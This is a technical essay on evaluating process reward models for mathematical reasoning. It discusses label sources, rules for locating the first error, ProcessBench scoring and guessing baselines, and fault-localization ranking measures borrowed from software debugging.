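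Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, examined whether completers locate the first error too early or too late. They had four completers locate it in ProcessBench solutions, with eight endings per step, and compared the results with the human labels. They also had each completer attempt every problem 16 times from scratch to measure how often it could solve it. The locations that came too early were mostly on problems the completer could rarely solve. On problems it usually solved, the location was often roughly right but tended to come too late, with small delays more common than large ones. Both shifts in the pens trace therefore occur in practice, and the completer's success rate on the whole problem gives some indication of which to expect.

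### What a PRM learns from these labels

A model trained on noisy labels can still be good if the noise averages out. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does by training PRMs on labels from different sources and evaluating them on ProcessBench. Scores are out of 100 and are the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones.

| Source of training labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
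|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (own data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge model (same own data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same problems and solutions and differ only in their labels. The judge is a critic model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Continuation labels do better than the judge's labels on grade-school problems, nearly as well on MATH, and far worse on the two olympiad-level sets. The PRM800K data has the best average with less than a third as many samples, but its problems and the model that wrote its solutions are also different, so its lead can't be attributed to human labelling alone.

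The two PRMs failed in different ways on OlympiadBench. The PRM trained on the team's own continuation labels reported errors in about 59% of the error-free solutions, as one would expect if many correct steps in hard problems had been labeled 0. The PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepted 93.8% of the error-free solutions but located the error in only 7.4% of the flawed ones.

Solutions with a right answer but a wrong step are especially useful for testing whether a PRM is checking steps or forecasting outcomes, since a good forecaster should score them highly. ProcessBench contains 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 1.2% of them, and one trained from the same base model on human labels located it in 28.2%.

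Zhang and colleagues also found that several published PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They attribute this to developers tuning PRMs to pick good answers. The labels could also contribute, because nothing remains to complete after the final step, so its label records only whether the answer is right.

### Filtering and correcting the labels

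Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 for the share of endings that must succeed, and found that performance got worse as the threshold rose. The most lenient rule, which accepts a step if any ending succeeds, worked best. A stricter rule would help with the pens trace, where requiring four right endings out of eight would correctly mark step 1 as the first error. But in hard problems, a stricter rule presumably rejects so many correct steps that this outweighs the errors it catches.

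To fix this, they combined the two automatic methods and kept a solution only if the judge's labels and the continuation labels put the first error at the same step. This filter would remove the pens trace, because a competent judge would mark step 1 and the hard labels mark step 2. About 40% of the 860,000 samples remained. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

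So the filter reduced the training data needed, but in that experiment it didn't locate errors better than the judge's labels alone. At a larger scale, the released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the 72-billion-parameter judge that did the filtering scored 61.2 when prompted as a critic. The PRM also found the error in 56.0% of the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers and wrong steps. A PRM can evidently outperform both sources of its labels.

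The filter may also explain why studies disagree about soft and hard labels. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between PRMs trained on soft labels and those trained on hard labels. Luo and colleagues found that soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy in classifying steps and hard labels 63.3%. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. A soft label of 0.38 on step 1 of the pens trace gives useful information when the hard label is wrong. Once the filter has removed such traces, the soft labels mainly give lower values to correct steps in difficult problems.

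Xie and colleagues used a judge for a narrower task. It checks whether each ending that reached the right answer explicitly corrected the step in question. If so, the ending counts as a failure for that step. In the pens trace, the three successes after step 1 would become failures, and the hard label would change from 1 to 0. Agreement with PRM800K's human labels rose for all seven completers, but never above 71%. This check can't fix the labels of correct steps from which the completer failed to reach the right answer, because a failed ending contains no evidence that the earlier step was correct.

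For those, the team used the PRM itself. After a first round of training, the PRM scored its own training data, and its score replaced any label that differed from it by more than a set margin. The team trained it again on the revised labels and repeated the process with smaller margins. A model could confirm its own mistakes this way, but the ProcessBench labels are independent of the procedure, and the score on them rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 with the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the retraining. In one example, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100, and the final one scored it 35.8.

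Ding and colleagues didn't use a judge. They kept only problems that the completer could usually solve, and replaced the hard labels just before the apparent error with soft labels divided by the completer's success rate on the whole problem. If that rate is 1 for the pens problem, step 1 gets 0.38 instead of 1, and the labels start to drop at the right step. Their best PRM scored 59.1 on ProcessBench. They present this as a rise from 19.9, but that is the score of the untrained base model prompted as a critic, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of cleaning the labels. The PRM trained on human labels, which scored 56.5, is a better comparison.

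| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 |
| Ding and colleagues | 80.9 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 44.2 |

Both corrected PRMs lead on the easier problems but fall behind on OlympiadBench, where Ding's PRM still flags errors in more than half of the correct solutions. Correction seems to work better when completers repair errors than when they can't finish correct work.

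The main argument for continuation labels is still their low cost. No human has to read the solution, and Ding's team generated its first 101,000 samples with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. But the method needs a known final answer to compare with, so it can't be applied directly to proofs.

### Value labels in search

Beam search keeps a few partial solutions, extends each in several ways and keeps the most promising results. Choosing them requires an estimate of how likely each one is to end well, which is what V measures. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024) calls its scorer a value model and uses it to guide a step-level beam search.

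*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two models trained on different labels. One, OVM, learned from solutions in which every step carried the label of the final outcome, which amounts to a continuation label computed from a single continuation. The other learned from human step labels. In a beam search on 500 MATH problems, OVM led to the right answer 75.2% of the time and the human-label model 59.8%. On ProcessBench, the human-label model did better, scoring 56.6 to OVM's 37.6. The two had different amounts and kinds of training data, so the size of the gaps means little, but the results show that a scorer can be better for search and worse at locating errors.

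The same paper reports a score of only 2.1 on ProcessBench for "pseudo-labels". These labels were the PRM's own confident predictions. From the start of training, any step it scored at least 0.9 was treated as correct, and any step it scored at most 0.1 was treated as wrong. The method sampled no continuations, so the result is not evidence against continuation labels.

Gan and colleagues also reject the assumption that success never returns. Their method, Reasoning State Propagation, estimates two probabilities for each step: a, that the step breaks a valid solution, and b, that it repairs an invalid one. If p is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

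p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

Suppose the pens trace had a step 5, "5 × 12 is really 60, so each friend gets 15". With a = 0.9 at step 1, validity drops from 1 to 0.1. If steps 2 to 4 neither break nor repair anything, validity stays at 0.1 until step 5, where a = 0 and b = 0.9 raise it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. The solution recovers, but step 1 is still the first step with a validity below 0.5.

This model applies outcome labels only at the last step and learns which earlier errors and corrections would explain them. Trained on outcomes alone, it scored 56.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.6 for OVM, which copied the outcome label to every step. Adding human step labels raised its score to 65.8. Final answers therefore contain some information about where errors are, and much of the harm from outcome labels comes from using them to label every step. However, the outcome data was cleaner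 than usual because a large reward model had already filtered out doubtful solutions.

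## Turning step scores into a predicted error location

Testing a PRM on ProcessBench requires a decision rule that turns its step scores into either one step number or −1 for "no error". Most papers describe this rule in only a line or two, but on the pens trace, the choice of rule determines whether the same five scores point to the multiplication error.

### Four rules, one trace

The five scores are 0.95, 0.70, 0.62, 0.31 and 0.12, and the true first error is step 1.

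| Decision rule | Predicted location |
|---|---|
| First step that scores below 0.5 | Step 3 |
| First step that scores below 0.75 | Step 1 |
| Lowest score | Step 4 |
| Largest drop from the previous score | Step 3 |
| Most probable error position | Step 1, barely |

Because the scores in this trace only fall, the threshold rule can place the first error at any step, or find no error, depending on the threshold. A threshold of 0.97 gives step 0, 0.65 gives step 2, 0.2 gives step 4, and 0.1 gives "no error".

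The lowest-score and largest-drop rules always select a step, even in a perfect solution. Using either on ProcessBench therefore requires a threshold for deciding when to answer −1, meaning no error. Scores also tend to keep falling after an error, and when they do, the lowest-score rule selects a step that is too late.

The most probable position takes a little arithmetic. Suppose each score r(t) is the probability that step t is correct, given that all the earlier steps are. The first error is at step t if every earlier step is correct and step t is not:

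P(first error at t) = r(0) × r(1) × … × r(t − 1) × (1 − r(t))

For the pens trace, this gives 0.050, 0.285, 0.253, 0.284 and 0.112 for steps 0 to 4, and 0.015 for "no error". Step 1 has a slightly higher probability than step 3 (0.2850 versus 0.2845). If the PRM had scored step 3 at 0.30 instead of 0.31, the rule would have selected step 3. Gadetsky and colleagues used this formula in training their unsupervised PRM, which learns to put high probability on positions that a language model rates as plausible.

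The formula depends on what a score means. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, attach correctness to the whole solution so far. On their definition, a solution that contains an error still contains it after ten more steps, so r(t) is the probability that nothing has gone wrong up to and including step t. The chance that the first error is at step t is then simply the drop:

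P(first error at t) = r(t − 1) − r(t)

with the score before step 0 set to 1. The pens trace now gives 0.05, 0.25, 0.08, 0.31 and 0.19, plus 0.12 for "no error", and the most probable position is step 3. So the largest-drop rule is also a most-probable-position rule, for scores with a different meaning. The disagreement over what PRM scores represent therefore changes the predicted location here.

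A drop rule also suits a value model. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trains one without any step labels. An ordinary reward model learns to score only finished responses, and its outputs before the end are close to noise. Nikulkov adds two penalties to the training. The first is on the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, which pushes every intermediate score towards the expected final score. The second is on the squared difference between neighbouring scores, which reduces noise but also discourages the sudden drops that a drop rule relies on. Nikulkov acknowledges that smoothness can reduce accuracy where a word carries real information.

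In one of Nikulkov's examples, a solution makes its mistake at the third step, going from 2y = 2 to y = 2. The scores stay flat for the two correct steps and fall sharply at the third, so any sensible drop rule would locate the error. The pens trace is harder, and the step with the largest drop depends on the scale used. The drops between successive scores are 0.25, 0.08, 0.31 and 0.19, so the largest is at step 3. If we undo the sigmoid and use the same network's raw outputs, the drops become 2.10, 0.36, 1.29 and 1.19, and the largest is at step 1.

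### Tuning on the benchmark

Most of the PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested for ProcessBench label each step as right or wrong, so the predicted error location is the first step labelled wrong. Two PRMs released by Skywork gave graded scores, which needed a threshold to separate right steps from wrong ones. For each of these PRMs, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold with the best result on GSM8K and used it on all four sets.

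The team also reported results using the best threshold for each set. On OlympiadBench, this raised the share of sound solutions that the larger Skywork model correctly accepted from 31.9% to 48.1%, but the share of flawed solutions in which it identified the right step rose only from 17.9% to 18.9%. The Omni-MATH results followed the same pattern. The GSM8K threshold was evidently too strict for the harder problems, where it caused many false alarms, and relaxing it barely improved localization. Averaged over the four sets, the better thresholds raised each Skywork model's score by about two points. Using the GSM8K threshold on the other sets therefore hurt these models, but not enough to explain their poor performance.

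A more flexible rule has more settings to tune. For each of several models, including his own, Nikulkov tried three ways of measuring a drop in score (the difference in raw scores, the difference after the sigmoid, and the ratio after the sigmoid) and kept the one that worked best on GSM8K, along with its best threshold. These models' GSM8K results are somewhat inflated because they come from the same 400 solutions he used to select the rule, so the other three sets are a fairer test.

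Jia and colleagues tuned the threshold on the MATH set instead. Their thresholds differ between training methods and also between base models trained with the same method. For OmegaPRM, the best threshold was 0.4 with a Qwen model and 0.2 with a smaller Llama model. On the pens trace, the predicted error is at step 3 with a threshold of 0.4 and at step 4 with 0.2.

Their own method needs no tuned threshold, but it has another setting that they chose on MATH. The model learns only from whether the final answer was right. It assigns an error probability p(t) to the solution up to each step, and the training combines these into one probability for the whole solution:

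combined probability = Σ w(t) × p(t), where w(t) is proportional to e^(p(t)/α)

A small α gives nearly all the weight to the point with the highest error probability, on the principle that a solution is only as sound as its weakest step. A large α approaches a plain average. If the error probabilities for the pens trace are one minus the scores, the combined value is 0.85 for α = 0.1 and 0.55 for α = 1. Taking the maximum would follow the principle most closely, but a model trained that way gave meaningful outputs only at the end of a solution, so it could not locate errors.

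The team tried 20 values of α and picked 1.0 based on its result on MATH. Higher values improved the results on the two olympiad-level sets and worsened them on GSM8K, so choosing α on a different set could have led to a different model.

Another team's reruns of several of the 2024 PRMs, reported in *SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026), also suggest that tuning matters. Four PRMs that label steps directly (Math-Shepherd's, two from the RLHFlow project and one trained on PRM800K) had averages within 1.5 points of the original ones. The larger Skywork model, which needs a threshold, averaged 37.3 instead of 42.1. A different threshold could explain the gap, but so could other details of the setup.

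### The ProcessBench score

ProcessBench calculates two accuracies for each set. A is the share of flawed solutions for which the model names exactly the labelled step, and B is the share of sound solutions for which it answers "no error". The headline score, F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × A × B ÷ (A + B)

F1 is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't do well by always giving the same kind of answer. Prompted as a critic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed every sound GSM8K solution but located only 15.5% of the errors. Its F1 is 26.8, whereas an ordinary average would be 57.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 44.4% of the errors but passed only 6.2% of the sound solutions, for an F1 of 10.9. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four F1 scores, so the 400 GSM8K solutions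 count as much as the 1,000 in each of the other sets.

Models with nearly equal F1 scores can behave very differently. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on PRM800K scored 50.7 and GPT-4o, used as a critic, scored 51.4. GPT-4o located 45.8% of the errors, compared with 35.7% for the PRM, but it also raised a false alarm on 42% of the sound solutions, compared with 13% for the PRM.

F1 also doesn't show whether a model fails on a flawed solution because it flags no step or because it flags the wrong one. This distinction matters more for the claim that PRMs find the first error. Let D be the share of flawed solutions in which the model flags any step, and L the share of those in which the flagged step is the first error. Then A, the share of all flawed solutions in which the model flags the first error, equals D × L.

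| | D: flags some step | L: right step, if it flags one | A | B | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 60% | 54% | 80% | 64.5 |
| Model 2 | 60% | 90% | 54% | 80% | 64.5 |

These two hypothetical models would get identical ProcessBench results. Model 1 is better at detecting that a solution contains an error, but it gives the wrong location for 40% of the flawed solutions it flags. Model 2 misses many errors, but a teacher could mostly trust the locations it does give.

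Few papers publish the split, even though both numbers can be computed from existing predictions without new labels. The Hard2Verify figures of Pandit and colleagues give an L of about 36% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM (28.0 ÷ 78.0) and about 67% for GPT-5, though GPT-5's two figures come from different prompts.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report in *GPRM* that a PRM without access to later steps located the first error in 49.2% of cases, named the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. So D is 86.8% and L is 57%, and misplaced alarms were almost three times as common as missed errors. When the model could also read the rest of the solution, the share of misplaced alarms fell to 15.7%. Their explanation is that a step can look like a mistake until a later step uses it.

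### What guessing would score

An accuracy of 15% at locating the first error is low, but it may still be better than guessing. The ProcessBench results tables list only models, so we need to calculate the guessing baselines.

Take a guesser that answers "no error" with probability q and otherwise picks one of the n steps at random. It passes a share q of the sound solutions and names the right step in (1 − q) ÷ n of the flawed ones. Its F1 is highest when q = 1 ÷ (1 + √n), and is then

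F1 = 2 ÷ (1 + √n)²

Flawed solutions in ProcessBench average 5.3 steps for GSM8K, 6.8 for MATH, 8.9 for OlympiadBench and 8.6 for Omni-MATH. With these lengths, the guesser scores about 18, 15, 13 and 13, or 15 on average. (Solutions vary in length, which would raise its score slightly.)

Some trained models barely beat the guesser. One of the RLHFlow PRMs scored 13.8 on OlympiadBench and 15.8 on Omni-MATH. The PRM that the Qwen team trained on Math-Shepherd's data scored 7.7 on Omni-MATH, below the guesser, because it accepted nearly every solution, whether or not it contained an error. The few flags it raised could still have been informative, but F1 doesn't show whether they were.

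A better guesser would use the fact that errors cluster early. In ProcessBench, a large share of them fall in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH, and in steps 1 to 5 for the two harder sets. If the commonest position holds a share c of the errors, a guesser that always names it can reach

F1 = 2 ÷ (1 + 1/√c)²

If c were 25%, for example, this score would be 22. On the two hardest sets, the larger Skywork PRM scored 22.9 and 21.0 with its GSM8K threshold, and Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 24.8 and 23.8. Anyone can calculate c from the public labels, and a paper that claims its PRM locates errors should report the resulting score next to the PRM's.

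A PRM could also learn to guess like this during training. Gadetsky's team ran into the problem because their training signal rewards positions that look plausible across a batch of solutions. The signal could be misleadingly high when every solution in the batch got the same answer, either "the first step is wrong" or "no error". They added a penalty that applies when such answers make up more than about three quarters of a batch.

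### The same model as a critic

Beating a guess is a low bar. A fairer opponent for a PRM is the model it was built from, prompted as a critic.

Gadetsky's team made such a comparison, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for both the PRM and the baseline. The baseline picks the most probable error position from the probabilities that the model gives to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. The PRM averaged 48.4 and the baseline 37.2. Their 15-point gain was on flawed Omni-MATH solutions, where accuracy rose from 19% to 34%.

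But this baseline has to judge each step immediately, without writing out its reasoning. In ProcessBench, the same Qwen model wrote a critique before naming a step, and it averaged 50.5 with one critique per solution and 52.2 with a majority vote over eight. The training therefore made the model much better at immediate judgments, but the trained model was slightly less accurate than the untrained model when the latter could reason in writing. The PRM still takes far less compute to run, because it scores every step in a single pass.

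A critic's score also depends on the procedure used. QwQ-32B-Preview, the best open critic in the original tests, averaged 71.5 with a majority vote over eight critiques and 49.1 with a single critique. The *GPRM* paper reports results for four procedures with GPT-4.1 on Agent Error Bench, a set of failed runs by AI agents. GPT-4.1 located the first error 28.0% of the time when asked for it directly, 18.7% with a binary search, 12.0% with a procedure labelled "brute force", and 45.0% with a method called AgentDebug. A critic baseline may therefore be weak mainly because of the procedure rather than the model.

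### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In the December 2024 ProcessBench results, critics did better than PRMs overall. Math-Shepherd's PRM averaged 31.5, and the best PRM, which was trained on PRM800K's human labels, averaged 56.5. Among the critics, GPT-4o averaged 61.9, and o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, averaged 87.9.

The table gives the accuracy on flawed solutions first and on sound solutions second.

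| Model | Tested | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 2024 | 32.4 / 91.7 | 18.0 / 82.0 | 15.0 / 71.1 | 14.2 / 73.0 | 31.5 |
| PRM800K PRM | 2024 | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 | 56.5 |
| o1-mini (critic) | 2024 | 88.9 / 97.9 | 83.5 / 95.1 | 80.2 / 95.6 | 74.8 / 91.7 | 87.9 |
| Unsupervised PRM | 2026 | 44 / 89 | 41 / 72 | 35 / 55 | 34 / 48 | 48.4 |
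| SPRM | 2026 | 55.5 / 94.8 | 52.4 / 76.0 | 48.1 / 60.0 | 48.6 / 60.2 | 60.0 |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | 2026 | 62.3 / 93.4 | 72.2 / 88.0 | 70.8 / 77.4 | 72.5 / 78.3 | 75.8 |

Several PRMs from 2026 use no step labels at all. Nikulkov's averaged 44.9 when trained on mathematics and 23.7 when trained on general preference data. The larger model by Jia's team averaged 40.2. SPRM did best of these, at 60.0, with a base model of only 4 billion parameters. (Its stated F1 on MATH is 0.8 points higher than its two accuracies imply, which would lower the average to 59.8.)

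SPRM's training first uses a small network to predict from a whole solution whether the final answer is right, then divides that prediction among the steps according to how much each contributed. A second signal records how often similar steps in other solutions led to success. The finished PRM scores steps using a weighted mix of both signals. Equal weights gave the average of 60.0. Putting three quarters of the weight on the first signal lowered it to 54.7, and putting three quarters on the second lowered it to 43.8. Bao and colleagues report these variations on ProcessBench, so if they also chose the weights there, the 60.0 is partly the result of tuning on the benchmark.

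SPRM beats the PRM trained on PRM800K by locating more errors in the three harder sets, but it also raises many more false alarms. On OlympiadBench, it flagged 40% of the sound solutions, compared with 13% for the older PRM. Someone who has to check every alarm might prefer the older PRM despite its lower F1.

GPRM has the highest average of the new PRMs, but it fits the definition of a PRM only loosely. For each step, it reads the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, and the rest of the solution, and then writes an analysis. A 4-billion-parameter version averaged 72.3 with the later steps and 56.3 without them, so much of GPRM's lead comes from seeing the whole solution, as a critic does. Reading the later steps takes little extra computation when the solution already exists. But a search that scores unfinished solutions must first complete each candidate, and doing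 so increased the text processed by 72%.

GPRM's lead over earlier PRMs is also smaller than it looks. The same paper gives GenPRM-7B, a 2025 model that writes an analysis before judging each step, an average of 74.3. With this many test solutions, sampling error alone gives GPRM's average a standard error of about 0.9 points, so its 1.5-point lead could be chance. Another 2025 model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, has the best PRM score here, with an average of 78.3 in Nikulkov's table, but it is about five times the size of GPRM and is missing from the comparison in *GPRM*.

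The 2026 papers on GPRM and SPRM both list o1-mini's 87.9 as the highest critic score. They therefore compare new PRMs with a critic from 2024, and today's leading models would probably do better. There may be little room for improvement on GSM8K, the easiest set, because o1-mini matched the label on 88.9% of its flawed solutions, about as often as a single human annotator did (87%).

The gap between GPRM and o1-mini also differs from set to set. On flawed Omni-MATH solutions, GPRM locates 72.5% of the errors and o1-mini locates 74.8%, and most of the difference in F1 comes from GPRM's false alarms. On GSM8K, GPRM passes 93.4% of the sound solutions but locates only 62.3% of the errors, compared with o1-mini's 88.9%. Oddly, GPRM locates errors less often in grade-school problems than in olympiad problems, which an average F1 would not show.

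## Ranking measures from software debugging

ProcessBench gives a PRM the same zero whether it ranks the true error second or last. Fault localization tools return ranked lists, so debugging researchers measure how far down the list the fault appears. Their measures also work on PRM scores, though some mean very little on a trace of five steps.

### Five measures

All five start from the rank of the true location when the candidates run from most to least suspicious. In the pens trace, the true error, step 1, has rank 4 when the steps run from lowest to highest PRM score. The first four measures are:

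top-N = number of cases with rank N or better ÷ number of cases

EXAM = rank ÷ number of candidates

mean first rank = sum of the ranks ÷ number of cases

mean reciprocal rank = sum of (1 ÷ rank) ÷ number of cases

The pens trace counts as a miss for top-1, top-2 and top-3. Its EXAM score is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 (lower is better) and its reciprocal rank is 0.25 (higher is better). Mean first rank gives the same weight to a drop from rank 50 to 51 as to a drop from 1 to 2, so a few very bad ranks can dominate the mean. Reciprocal rank falls by 0.5 between ranks 1 and 2 but by less than 0.01 between ranks 10 and 11.

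The "first" in mean first rank refers to the faulty line that comes first in the ranking. One bug can have several faulty lines, and the usual convention is to count only the rank of that one, assuming that a developer who has found it can work out the others.

Average precision accounts for all the faulty lines. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) use it alongside top-N and EXAM in *MBFL-DKMR*. At the rank of each faulty line, they divide the number of faulty lines found so far by that rank, then average the results. Mean average precision is the average of these scores over all cases. In the proof that never covers the odd numbers, either step 2 or step 5 is a defensible first error. If a PRM ranks step 5 first and step 2 third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.83.

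That is a poor result for a PRM that ranked an acceptable step first. Average precision suits bugs in which the developer needs to find every faulty line. Here either step would do, so the rank of the first acceptable step is the better measure. When there is only one true location, average precision equals 1 ÷ rank, so mean average precision and mean reciprocal rank are the same on a benchmark like ProcessBench, which labels a single first error.

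These measures can distinguish between PRMs that receive the same right-or-wrong verdict. PRM B in this table is invented, as is PRM A from the running example.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 (error) | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Rank of step 1 | Reciprocal rank | EXAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| PRM B | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |

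With a threshold of 0.5, both PRMs incorrectly predict step 3. But PRM B ranks the multiplication error as the second most suspicious step, while PRM A ranks it above only step 0.

### Why debugging research moved to absolute ranks

EXAM was long the most common measure in fault localization. It grew out of an earlier score for the percentage of code that a developer does *not* have to examine. A percentage makes programs of different sizes comparable, but it can also make a useless tool look good. De Souza and colleagues give the example of a tool that places the fault within the most suspicious 1% of a 100,000-line program, where the developer may still have to read 1,000 lines. They conclude that percentages are useful for comparing techniques but don't show how well a technique would work in practice.

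Zou, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations*, make a stronger case against EXAM. They tested 11 techniques on 357 real faults from five Java projects, which average 138,000 lines of code. Four of the techniques are enough to show the problem:

| Technique | Source of the ranking | Faults ranked first | Faults in the top 10 | EXAM |
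|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | Passing and failing tests | 16 | 156 | 0.033 |
| MUSE | Effects of small changes to the code | 24 | 68 | 0.304 |
| Stack trace | Functions active at a crash | 20 | 38 | 0.311 |
| BugLocator | Text of the bug report | 0 | 3 | 0.212 |

BugLocator put no faults in its top five, yet it has a better EXAM score than MUSE, which ranked 24 faults first. Zou and colleagues argue that a developer will look at perhaps the first 5 or 10 suggestions, and an automatic repair tool will use the first 200 or so. Everything below that is irrelevant to the user, but it makes up most of the list, so it dominates EXAM. They recommend counting the faults in the top few places and report EXAM only so that readers can compare their results with older papers.

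Ochiai's average EXAM score of 0.033 would mean reading about 4,600 lines of a typical project if every line were a candidate. But Ochiai placed 44% of the faults within the first ten statements, so the average comes mostly from faults ranked too low for anyone to find them with the list.

Evidence about developers' habits gives some support to the cut-off at five or ten. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that 73.58% of developers inspect only the top five suggestions, though how people use such lists in practice is harder to establish.

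### Ties

Programs produce many ties, so Zou and colleagues use the expected rank of the first faulty statement if the tied ones appear in random order. Suppose t statements tie, the first of them occupies place s, and f of them are faulty. Their formula is a sum over possible positions, which simplifies to

expected rank = s + (t − f) ÷ (f + 1)

Rezaalipour and Furia, who adopted this measure for their Python study, give an example in which three statements share places 8 to 10 and two of them are faulty. The expected rank is 8 + 1/3 = 8.33. Averaging the three places would give 9, which is too high because the developer needs to reach only one of the two faulty statements.

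An averaged rank can still mislead because it favours techniques that produce many ties, as Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021) warn in *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques*. The effect is large on short traces. A broken PRM that scored every step of the pens trace 0.5 would tie all five steps, so the expected rank of the error would be 1 + 4/2 = 3, which is better than the 4 that PRM A gets.

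Computing top-N from expected ranks distorts the results further. A rank of 3 counts as a hit for top-3, so the broken PRM would score 100% on five-step traces, although a random order puts the error in the top three only 60% of the time. Top-1 scores can be too low instead. If the error is one of two steps tied for first, its expected rank is 1.5 and it counts as a miss, even though picking one of the two at random would find it half the time. Averaging the top-N result, rather than the rank, over random orders of the tied steps avoids both problems.

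A PRM with finely graded scores will rarely produce ties, but a critic model that names one step leaves all the others tied for second place. If a critic names step 3 of the pens trace, the other four steps share places 2 to 5, and the true error has an expected rank of 3.5. That is slightly better than PRM A's rank, but only because the critic didn't rank step 1 against the other unnamed steps.

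### Tools that return no location

Some tools return a short list that omits the fault, or return nothing. EXAM is undefined in such cases, and Rezaalipour and Furia exclude them from its average. A tool could therefore improve its average by returning nothing for hard bugs. To prevent this, they also report a rank that they compute after adding every missing program location to the end of the list.

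A 2026 study of Dafny handles the problem differently. Dafny is a programming language in which programmers state what their code must achieve, and a verifier checks the code against that statement without running it. When the check fails, the programmer learns which requirement the code violates but often not which line is to blame. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization*, compared several tools for ranking the lines, using 500 programs with one artificial fault each. Their version of EXAM is

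EXAM = r ÷ (N − 1)

where N is the number of candidate lines and r is the number of correct lines that the programmer reads before reaching the faulty one. It runs from 0 for a perfect ranking to 1 for the worst possible one. The pens trace gets 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. If the tool's list has t lines and the fault isn't among them, Silva and colleagues assume that the programmer reads the remaining lines in random order, so r becomes t + (N − t − 1) ÷ 2. An empty list then gets exactly 0.5.

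This rule had a large effect on one tool, SNAP, which returned nothing for 39.2% of the programs. Its EXAM score was 0.324, and the empty lists account for 0.392 × 0.5 = 0.196 of that. On the 297 programs for which every method returned something, SNAP scored 0.212. That was still worse than the 0.186 scored by a random baseline, which shuffled the lines of the function where the verifier had reported the failure. SNAP beat the baseline, with 0.359 against 0.479, when the researchers counted only the lines of that function as candidates, so an EXAM score is hard to interpret without knowing which lines were candidates.

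Silva and colleagues also report how often each tool's list included the fault. The table compares their main method, CNTM, with a language model that read the code and listed suspicious lines. CNTM combines several ways the program can fail.

| | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Fault in list | EXAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNTM | 43% | 71% | 78% | 84.0% | 0.109 |
| Language model | 58% | 65% | 68% | 72.6% | 0.159 |

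The language model is clearly better at ranking the faulty line first. It alone did so in 141 programs, and CNTM alone in 67. CNTM more often includes the line in its top three and in longer lists, although the difference in EXAM is not statistically significant. The prompt's instruction to prefer shorter lists probably contributed to this pattern.

A PRM does the equivalent of returning an empty list when it gives the verdict "no error" on a flawed solution. With a threshold of 0.1, PRM A flags nothing in the pens trace, and the Dafny study's rule would give it 0.5. Its full ranking gets 0.75, which is worse, so the PRM would look better for having missed the error. The rule makes sense for a programmer who knows the program is faulty and will keep looking. Someone who trusts the PRM's verdict will stop looking, so missed errors should be counted separately.

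### Short traces

A random ranking of 138,000 lines puts the fault in the top five about 0.004% of the time, so researchers who work on large programs can ignore chance. PRM researchers have to account for it because solutions have far fewer steps. This table gives a rough estimate of how often a random ranking would put the error in the top N steps, calculated by dividing N by the average number of steps in the flawed solutions of each ProcessBench set.

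| Problems | Average steps | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.3 | 19% | 38% | 57% | 94% |
| MATH | 6.8 | 15% | 29% | 44% | 74% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 11% | 22% | 34% | 56% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | 12% | 23% | 35% | 58% |

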